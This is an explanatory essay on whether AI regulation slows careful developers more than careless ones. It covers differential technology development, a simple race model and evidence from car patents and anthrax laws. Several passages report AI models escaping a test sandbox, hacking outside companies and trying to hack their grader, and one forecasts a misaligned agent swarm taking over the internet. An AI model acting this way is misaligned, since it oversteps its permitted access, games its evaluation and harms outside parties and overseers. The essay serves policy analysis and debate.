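# Whether regulating AI development slows safe projects more than unsafe ones, and how to judge an intervention's differential effect

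## The question and its background

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) can change which developers get ahead as well as how fast the whole field moves. Suppose two companies are each trying to build the most capable AI system. One tests every model for months and holds it back if the tests turn up something worrying. The other releases its models with little testing. A government then requires every developer to pass a safety review before training a larger model. The careful company complies and waits, while the careless one moves its training to another country, hides it, or submits forms that nobody checks. A year later, AI has advanced more slowly than it would have without the rule, and the careless company is in the lead.

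People who worry about AI have argued for about twenty-five years over how often restrictions on AI development slow safe projects more than unsafe ones. They have also argued over whether lawmakers or companies can design restrictions that do the reverse, and what they should do when nobody can tell which effect a restriction will have. A restriction here means any law, treaty, company rule or other measure meant to slow, stop or set conditions on some AI development, from a duty to publish test results to a worldwide ban.

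### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, and "the frontier" is also shorthand for the few companies that build them. Those in the United States include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Those in China include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Their best-known products are built on large language models. A developer makes one by running a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Engineers call this stage pretraining. Further training then rewards the model for useful answers and finished tasks. The model can hold a conversation or work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps, writing and running programs, and using the internet. Developers sometimes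 run many agents together in a swarm.

Rules for frontier AI must specify which developers they cover, and the cutoff is partly arbitrary. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules that, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps) and that also either earns over $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expected the computing threshold to become outdated, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power as methods improve. So it proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually switching to thresholds based on what a model can do.

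### Why some people expect a catastrophe

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become the most prominent advocate of slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists risks including loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Misuse means that a person with bad intentions gets help from a capable system. Loss of control is possible because training shapes a model's aims, which developers don't program directly. They have to work out afterwards, largely from tests, what the model has learned, and it may have learned to score well in a way nobody intended. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei also raises the problem that a powerful enough model may evade the tests.

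An incident in July 2026 made this less hypothetical. During an internal OpenAI test, several models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then used a chain of software flaws and stolen login details to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public use, according to Inc. Russia. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a swarm with the same misalignment (aims that diverge from what its developers want) and greater abilities. He estimates that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars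 of damage.

Amodei is equally worried about speed. AI systems increasingly do the research that produces their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks this has caused most of the acceleration in AI since about the summer of 2026. If capabilities advance faster and safety research does not, the gap between them widens.

Some people expect far worse than an expensive botnet. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Catastrophe" in this debate can therefore mean anything from a very costly attack on infrastructure to human extinction, and two people who both say they fear one may have quite different events in mind.

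Others doubt the premise. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected its large economic effects to take decades, called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and argued that people can stay in control without drastic policy. They also warned that drastic interventions based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Their essay predates the incidents of 2026, but Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, still dismissed the risks as overblown that September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

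### Why the order might matter

In most industries, which firm gets to market first makes little difference to public safety. People think AI might be different for several reasons. If AI systems help to build their successors, a small lead could become a large one. If the first very capable system escapes its developer's control, there may be no second chance to get it right. A well-behaved system could also help to contain a badly behaved one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Governments also care about who is first. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and US President Donald Trump has said more bluntly that "whoever wins AI wins".

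A careful company might also do good without finishing first, by getting others to adopt responsible practices. Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top" and is explicit that, for Anthropic, it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices swayed them, and by Amodei's account those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A leading company can influence others more, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this view, a rule that makes the careful company lose its lead does damage even if nobody is about to finish, because its example then has less influence on other companies.

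All this assumes that at least one project in the race deserves to win. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". For someone who holds this view, which project leads matters much less than how much time is left before any of them succeeds.

### Friendly AI, careful developers and safe projects

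The dispute and some of its vocabulary are older than the companies now at the centre of it. Writers in the early 2000s used "Friendly AI" to mean a very capable AI that reliably acts for people's good, and "unfriendly AI" to mean one that does not. An AI can be unfriendly without malice if it pursues some other aim and people are in the way.

*Regulation and AI Risk*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, collects proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. In 2010 John McGinnis argued that governments should leave AGI development unregulated and fund safe projects. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested in 2012 that review boards should vet AGI research, as they already vet medical and social research at universities. In 2015 Kaushal and Nolan objected that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to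 skirt them. Like McGinnis, they preferred public funding, possibly on the scale of a Manhattan Project, for projects that met set criteria.

"Friendly" describes an AI, and applying the word to the people who build it causes much confusion. A careful developer puts a lot of effort into safety. A safe project is one whose AI would not cause a catastrophe, and a careful developer's project can still be unsafe. Anthropic, for instance, has presented itself as more safety-conscious than other frontier companies. Yet Prothom Alo reported that some of its Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed a further case in September.

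### What a restriction can consist of

The lightest restrictions require developers to disclose information to the public or a regulator. Anthropic backed such bills in California, New York and Illinois before deciding, in June 2026, that transparency was no longer enough. It then called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. Amodei compared this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical inspections before it flies.

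Inspectors can also work continuously inside the company. Amodei wants frontier developers to give outside evaluators employee-like access, so that the evaluators can examine how a company trains its models and report incidents as well as assess the finished product. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

Other rules would limit the pace of development directly. Under a checkpoint system, a developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would have to show specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. OpenAI proposed a related limit in November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The industry would cap how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the cap as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend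 on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. One measure would be perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he says that regulation is not enough and that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development.

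Restrictions also differ in whom they reach. A company can bind only itself. Rival companies that agree to slow down together may violate competition law, so Amodei thinks they would need targeted exemptions. A national law generally applies only within the country's borders, but some are meant to have effects abroad. The United States, for example, limits exports of advanced AI chips. Amodei wants tighter controls on those chips, on the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The controls he wants are designed to affect Chinese developers.

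### The slowdown debate of 2026

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised it for missing most of the technical nuance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Both companies had changed their positions by June 2026. Anthropic asked for the option of a pause, and a few days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved. By then 1,178 employees of leading AI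 companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal urging the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI if the need arose.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay that took its title from the same phrase, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to stop. Altman and Musk publicly agreed within a day or so. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, and House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned against losing the country's edge, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, called Amodei's proposed steps "actually pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. China's foreign ministry rejected the calls for a slowdown that same month.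 In December, senior Chinese AI figures also rejected them at a forum in Hong Kong, where Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to the Free Press Journal.

Critics at home questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, said the proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals, and told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar point, saying Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that anyone else do the same.

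OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their own work. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 and moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety. It has since cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to its rivals.

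## What a differential effect is and how it is measured

A differential effect is how much more an intervention slows or speeds one kind of work than another. In this debate, the two kinds are usually unsafe and safe AI work. The intervention can be a law, a treaty, a research grant, or a company's decision to shelve a model. When OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause, it is comparing its speed with that of its rivals, which did not slow down.

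If an intervention slows safe work by a fraction x and unsafe work by a fraction y, its differential effect is y − x. A licensing rule that slows safe projects by 30% and unsafe ones by 10% has a differential effect of minus 20 percentage points, so it favours the unsafe projects. A subsidy for safe projects makes x negative, because it speeds them up. Both fractions compare the actual speed of the work with the speed it would have had without the intervention. Last year's speed is the wrong baseline in a field that keeps accelerating, because every developer may move faster after a new law than before it even if the law slowed some of them.

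The difference y − x determines which side gains, but the size of the gain also depends on how much speed each side has left. The ratio (1 − x)/(1 − y) captures this and is the number that matters in a race. If a rule slows safe work by 50% and unsafe work by 60%, safe work keeps 0.5 of its speed and unsafe work 0.4, so safe work gains 25% relative to unsafe work. If a rule leaves safe work alone and slows unsafe work by 10%, the difference is still ten percentage points, but the relative gain is only 11%.

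### Careful developers, safety research and protective technologies

"Safe work" can mean several things, and a policy can look good on one meaning and bad on another.

Many people compare developers, asking whether a rule delays careful companies more than careless ones, because they expect it to matter who builds advanced AI first. Others compare kinds of research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research tries to make them do what people intend and to catch them when they don't. Large developers typically do both, so a rule can change a company's balance between the two without changing its position relative to competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the idea, compared whole technologies, contrasting protective ones, such as vaccines, with dangerous ones, such as biological weapons.

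These comparisons gave different results for the slowdown in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some work on new models and moved staff to safety, so safety research advanced relative to capability research inside the two companies. But both companies lost ground to developers who kept going. For anyone who counts them as the careful developers, the decision was good on the first comparison and bad on the second. Someone who regards frontier AI itself as the dangerous technology will mostly care that two of its biggest makers slowed down.

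Safety research and capability research are also hard to separate, because a method that makes a model more reliable can make it more useful. Some alignment work has plausibly brought superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) closer, as Michael Nielsen (*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024) and others have argued.

### From Bostrom to differential technology development

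Bostrom set out the idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology. Imperfect enforcement might be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with nanobots (microscopic machines) that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could wipe out humanity. He wrote that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order they arrive. So he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, above all any that reduce the hazards of others. For example, he argued that defences against nanoweapons should come before many countries have the weapons, and that governments should promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological warfare agents as long as possible.

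Bostrom also compared developers. He called a development neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, but called such a development an advantage if a "responsible" country makes it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the date of an invention, the identity of the inventor and the circumstances all shape what the invention does to the world. He was answering people who say that slowing research is futile because somebody will do it anyway. *Superintelligence* includes a version of their premise, the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom also noticed that researchers raise the futility objection when governments cut their funding but almost never when governments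 increase it, although it applies equally to both. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects these passages.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", which means putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of risk-increasing intellectual progress. They thought a good outcome from AI depended partly on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, and those solutions would not be technologies. They wanted AI safety research to progress faster than capabilities research, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, treats differential technological development as part of differential intellectual progress, and both as part of "differential progress", which also includes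 changes such as the spread of democracy. The post adds that differential progress is not always good, since slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea into academic research on technology policy with *Differential technology development* (2022). They recommended delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing others that reduce it. They said this requires someone who can foresee or identify a technology's effects and someone who can change its timing, and found that both are sometimes possible. In the first version of the paper, they called the idea a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023 they had revised the abstract to call it one lens for generating options, which governments should then weigh more broadly.

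In a separate book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples of each kind of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the dangerous thing, as seat belts do. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal. Sandberg thinks a technology's effects are easiest to anticipate when the danger follows from a defining feature, improvement is gradual, or the technology spreads slowly. For example, physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one.

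Sandberg also gives examples of people failing to foresee a technology's effects. When Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg concludes that the approach works well for technologies with direct effects but badly for general-purpose ones, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology gets, but he still finds it "very clear" that applying the approach to AI means speeding up safety methods relative to capabilities.

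### Objections to the category

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology, and of the sciences beneath it, are so intertwined that in the long run only eliminating all technological progress would hold back the harmful parts. People who had tried to separate secret military science from open science had succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the passage as a warning to anyone who hopes to develop the good technology without the bad. A five-year separation would still matter a great deal to someone who expects the decisive AI systems within five years.

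Nielsen accepts Bostrom's aim but doubts that the category is clear enough to use. He gives five examples of technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways, often with each side thinking its classification is obvious. A missile shield is defensive, unless it makes a country less afraid of retaliation and so more willing to strike first. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack allow one country to devastate another, but they are meant to deter anyone from attacking first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments influence over people's minds. Vaccines protect people, but a government can withhold them from an enemy. Geoengineering may limit climate change, but Bostrom's list of things not to develop includes a form that would let a single person alter the climate.

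AI is the hardest technology to classify. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people survive nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and he wonders whether the classification just follows what people fear at the time. Delaying AI alone also leaves people exposed to other dangerous technologies in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers slowing all risky technologies together, but says the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve. It adds that delaying AI alone by another year might still reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of these technologies, but that delaying it by centuries probably would not.

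Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies, without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. He doesn't offer a replacement for the category, but advises having independent people judge each line of work and repeating the judgement regularly.

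His objection is less of a problem for comparing developers, because one can ask which of two companies a rule delays more without deciding whether AI is a protective technology, though one still has to decide which company is careful.

### A simple race

Suppose careful and careless projects are both trying to build the first very capable AI. The careful projects together succeed at a constant rate of a per year, and the careless ones at a rate of b. A rate of 0.1 means the chance of success on any given day is about one in 3,650. The chance that a careful project succeeds first is a/(a + b), no matter when the first success comes. The average wait for that first success is 1/(a + b) years.

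Now a restriction slows the careful projects by the fraction x and the careless ones by y. The chance that a careful project is first becomes

a(1 − x) / (a(1 − x) + b(1 − y)).

The restriction multiplies the odds a/b by (1 − x)/(1 − y). This factor is greater than 1 only if y > x, so the careful projects' chance rises only if the restriction slows careless projects by a larger fraction than careful ones.

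Take a = b = 0.1. Without a restriction the chance is 50% and the average wait is 5 years. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.1, the careful rate falls to 0.07 and the careless rate to 0.09. The chance that a careful project is first drops to 0.07/0.16, or 43.75%, and the average wait grows to 1/0.16, or 6.25 years. Other interventions give other combinations:

| Intervention | x | y | Chance a careful project is first | Average wait |
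|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5 years |
| Slows careful projects more | 0.3 | 0.1 | 43.75% | 6.25 years |
| Slows both equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 6.25 years |
| Slows careless projects more | 0.1 | 0.3 | 56.25% | 6.25 years |
| Slows both a lot, careful ones slightly more | 0.5 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 9.5 years |
| Subsidy for careful projects | −0.2 | 0 | 54.5% | 4.5 years |

The careful projects' relative position and the time gained before the first success are separate quantities. Three of the restrictions delay the first success by the same 1.25 years, but one worsens the careful projects' position, one leaves it unchanged and one improves it. The harshest restriction has a slightly unfavourable differential effect but nearly doubles the wait for the first success. The subsidy improves the careful projects' chances but brings the first success forward by almost half a year,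 so someone who thinks that no project is ready would say it makes things worse.

The same restriction also changes the careful projects' chance of winning by different amounts depending on who is ahead. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.1, their odds always fall to seven ninths of what they were. Their chance falls by 6.25 percentage points if the race is even, but by only 2.5 points if they start with a 90% chance.

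Whether 1.25 years are worth 6.25 points depends on what people do with the time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, lists institution building and safety research among the possible uses. In one version of the model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, and wider use either slows this change or leaves its rate the same. Some safety research is also serial, meaning its steps must happen in order, so hiring more people can't make up for the missing years.

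More time doesn't always mean less danger, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI that each use up a year of lead, and finds that whether they lower or raise the risk depends on how productive safety research is. When that research is a quarter as productive as the model's central estimate, a rule that caps the level of risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development has to go so slowly that a smaller monthly danger adds up to a larger total over many more months. The result also depends on how the model defines the monthly danger, so the figure is weak evidence about the real world.

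### What the race model assumes

The formula holds only under assumptions that are false in detail, some of them importantly so.

The model assumes constant rates, so a project's chance of succeeding tomorrow is the same after ten years of work as on the first day. Projects can differ in speed, but none can have a lead. Real projects accumulate models, data and staff, so a developer that is two years ahead would probably still be ahead after a one-year pause. The rates would also rise over time if AI systems do more and more of the research, and a small early delay could then matter more than the formula implies.

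The model treats the two groups as independent. If careless developers copy the careful ones' published methods, they would slow down when the careful ones do, even if no rule applied to them, which would raise y. The model also assumes that developers never move between groups. A testing requirement might turn a careless developer into a careful one, and that could do more than a change in speed. If a rule moved a quarter of the careless work to the careful side and slowed nobody, the careful projects' chance would rise from 50% to 62.5%.

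Only the first success counts in this race. That assumption fits the fear that one escaped system decides everything, but it fits poorly with the view that many developers will reach similar abilities within months of one another, because a careless developer could then do damage even if it finished second. The model also doesn't specify what happens when a careful project wins, and a careful developer's AI can still be unsafe.

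Finally, x and y are the slowdowns that actually happen. A rule that is worded the same for everyone can produce quite different values of x and y if one group obeys it and the other doesn't. Because the text of a statute doesn't determine these values, someone has to estimate them, and researchers in other fields have tried to estimate similar effects.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Economists study a close relative of differential progress called "directed technical change", as a commenter on the Convergence Analysis post pointed out. They ask what makes inventors work on one kind of technology rather than another. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), one of the most careful empirical studies, examines whether higher fuel prices shift carmakers' inventions from combustion engines to cleaner vehicles.

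The economists counted patents, classing those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for the internal combustion engine as "dirty". Patent offices had already sorted them into detailed technical classes, so the economists could assign each patent without asking the company what it was for. To leave out trivial inventions, they used only patents taken out in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. That gave 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents since 1978. The main analysis followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

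Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies sell in different countries, so Aghion and colleagues worked out a separate fuel price for each company. They weighted each country by the share of the company's patents filed there from 1965 to 1985, before the period they analysed. A company with 20 of its 30 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany would get two thirds of its price from the United States and one third from Germany, before a further adjustment for the size of each economy. They could then test whether a company changed direction when fuel became more expensive in its own markets, compared with other companies in the same year. Comparing years of high and low fuel prices would have been misleading, since much else changes from year to year.

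A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones the next year. In the definition above, x is about −0.10 and y about 0.06, so clean invention gains roughly 16% relative to dirty invention. Since dirty patents were almost three times as common, the total number of patents would fall by only about 2%. Higher fuel prices redirected invention and hardly slowed it. Supporters of carefully targeted AI restrictions hope for the same effect.

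The economists also separated "grey" patents, which make combustion engines burn less fuel, from the rest of the dirty category. A 10% higher fuel price cut the remaining, purely dirty patents by about 8%. The estimated effect on grey patents was slightly positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents but raised grey ones, probably because most of the money went to energy efficiency. The measured differential effect therefore depends partly on how the analyst classifies grey work, which is also common in AI research.

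Past invention strongly shaped later invention. Companies with more combustion-engine patents went on to produce more of them, and companies whose inventors lived in countries with a lot of clean invention were more likely to develop clean technology themselves. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, accumulated clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices worldwide brought this forward to 2020. Accumulated clean knowledge also led to more clean invention, so an early push had more effect than a late one.

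The finding for dirty patents is better supported than the one for clean patents. When the economists used a different statistical method, the effect on clean patents became small and very uncertain, while the effect on dirty patents grew so large that they found it implausible. They attribute these results to their data violating an assumption of that method, which is a reasonable explanation. But a third method, which agreed with the main one for the full period, also shows no effect on clean patents when the sample starts in 1991. Using fuel taxes instead of fuel prices shrinks the estimates to less than half their size. The direction of the shift is well supported, but 10% is only a rough estimate of its size.

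Environmental attitudes, as well as prices, can redirect invention. In a later study of 8,562 car-industry firms that patented in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012, Aghion and other economists found that firms were more likely to innovate in the clean direction when they were more exposed to environmental attitudes, and that strong competition between firms increased this effect.

### Anthrax research after 2001

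Rules on dangerous pathogens resemble AI regulation more closely than fuel taxes do, because they put conditions on the research itself. In 1996 the US Congress told the health department to list "select agents", the microbes and toxins that could threaten the public, and to set rules for transferring them and training people to handle them. After someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in autumn 2001, Congress restricted who could have access to the listed agents in the USA PATRIOT Act and tightened oversight further in a 2002 bioterrorism law, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. The scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later suggested that such policies might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable, an argument that *Pathogen Security* discusses. Their worry is similar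 to the one about AI regulation, that a safety rule might mostly slow the people who work on protection.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such damage in research published on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella*, another bacterium, as a control. By several measures the field was thriving after 2002, with more papers, more authors, newcomers arriving faster, and more organisations working together.

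Relative to funding, however, output fell. Scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million before 2002 and 3 afterwards, the study's leader, Elizabeth Casman, told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The cost per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Across the two pathogens, the researchers estimated that costs rose roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, which adds that the laws restricted international collaboration.

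It is hard to say how much of this the laws caused. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* notes that the government increased funding for this research at about the same time. A sudden increase in funding usually produces fewer papers per dollar even without new rules, because laboratories have to build facilities and train people before they publish. The comparison with *Klebsiella* helps to rule out changes that affected all of microbiology, but not the effect of money that went mainly to the listed agents. The study therefore provides good evidence that this research became more expensive, but weaker evidence that the laws were the main reason.

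The study has a bigger gap as a measure of the differential effect, because it covers only scientists who publish, and people planning a biological attack don't. At best it estimates x, the laws' effect on legitimate research, but not y, their effect on attackers. If the laws also made it much harder for a would-be attacker to obtain anthrax, their differential effect could have been excellent despite the harm to legitimate research.

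Sandberg's chapter has one case with evidence about both scientists and criminals, though without measured rates. Decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the banned drugs, while criminals kept finding new ways to make fentanyl and designing new substances to fall outside the law. Sandberg attributes this difference to researchers usually working openly and needing funding and prestige, while criminals are already breaking the law.

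### What a study of AI would need

A comparable study of an AI law would need to measure each developer's speed, perhaps by how long it takes to reach a fixed level of ability on the same tests. Suppose careful developers took seven months on average to reach each new level before a law and ten months after it, while developers outside the law stayed at seven. The law would have cut the careful developers' speed to 0.7 of what it was, so x would be 0.3. The researchers would also need the same figures for several years before the law, to check that the two groups' speeds had followed the same trend.

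Researchers would also have to classify developers as careful or careless before the law took effect, using evidence other than the developers' own publicity. They could use the share of staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety, or its record of releasing models before finishing tests. A study comparing safety research with capability research would have to classify individual projects, which have no ready-made classes like those of the patent offices. Independent reviewers could label a sample of projects without knowing which company ran them, with a separate category for work that advances both safety and capabilities.

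The laws would have to affect some developers more than others for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Fuel taxes gave the car study this kind of variation. For AI, researchers could use the share of each company's revenue, staff and computing power in each state or country before that place passed a law. They could also compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's proposal, if companies did not deliberately stay under it. But the car study had 3,412 patent holders and there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so even a large effect could be hard to tell from chance. Including smaller developers would make the sample larger, but they may respond quite differently.

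Spending and staffing records would show whether a developer slowed down because of the law or because its budget changed, which the anthrax figures don't show. Developers keep most of these records private, and the developers most willing to share them may well be the careful ones. To estimate y, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on developers' cooperation, such as chip sales, electricity use at data centres, and the movement of staff and training runs to other countries.

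## The original argument that regulation favours unsafe projects

The claim that restrictions would help unsafe AI projects more than safe ones goes back at least to 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Creating Friendly AI* is a book-length proposal for designing an AI that reliably acts for people's good. Its policy chapter gives a minus sign to regulation and to relinquishment, which means giving up a technology altogether. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, had called for relinquishment in *Wired* the year before. The chapter gives a plus to selective support, which means choosing the work one likes and speeding it up.

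Yudkowsky judged policies by their effect on relative speeds of development, since he thought an AI might improve itself so quickly that the first project to succeed would decide the outcome for everyone. He wrote that people who campaigned against AI were unlikely to notice if they helped unfriendly AI relative to Friendly AI, or slowed Friendly AI relative to computing power. He also wanted AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought a Friendly AI could help people manage nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would be much less help in managing AI.

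His case rests on five premises:

1. The most advanced projects have the ablest researchers, who are also the likeliest to make an AI Friendly.
2. Lawmakers, or a committee they appoint, would enforce a wrong theory of how to make AI safe.
3. A ban would hand the lead to fringe groups or rogue states that care less about safety.
4. Computing power would keep growing during a ban, which makes AI easier to build but does not make it easier to build safely.
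5. Support for Friendly AI does some good from the start, whereas regulation and bans do nothing until their advocates have enough political power to impose them.

Yudkowsky also assumed that safety would take little extra work. He expected even a reckless project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careful project would therefore lose little time to a careless one, and differences in funding and talent would matter more. He made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI needs. Programmers could then evolve an AI by trial and error, and safety would become the larger part of the work. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects but not a hundred.

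### Able researchers and their employers

Yudkowsky said he would rather trust the competition that puts the smartest researchers in front than a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He conceded that a review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, even if the board understood Friendly AI no better than the average researcher. But it would also impose its ideas on all the other leading projects, and he expected this to do more harm than good.

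This reasoning fits poorly with his belief that the first success decides everything. If a single bad project can cause a catastrophe, the worst project in the leading group matters more than the average one. A board that reliably stopped the worst project might then be worth having even if it considerably burdened the others.

The frontier companies did attract very able researchers, but that has not yet been enough to ensure that they can control their models. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July 2026 are much better evidence of this than of the risk of catastrophe, for which they are weak evidence because they did little damage.

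Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected early on that Yudkowsky was focusing on the wrong people. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the corporations and governments that own the largest AIs will choose their values, whatever the researchers want. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. Even if a researcher with good intentions makes the breakthrough, he argued, rich organisations will get hold of it because the researcher publishes it, sells it or works for them. A government may also seize it, as Hibbard says happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He wrote that the dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

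Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, working through government regulation, could force these organisations to build AI that serves everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules, and compared this to the laws that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. He also accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process.

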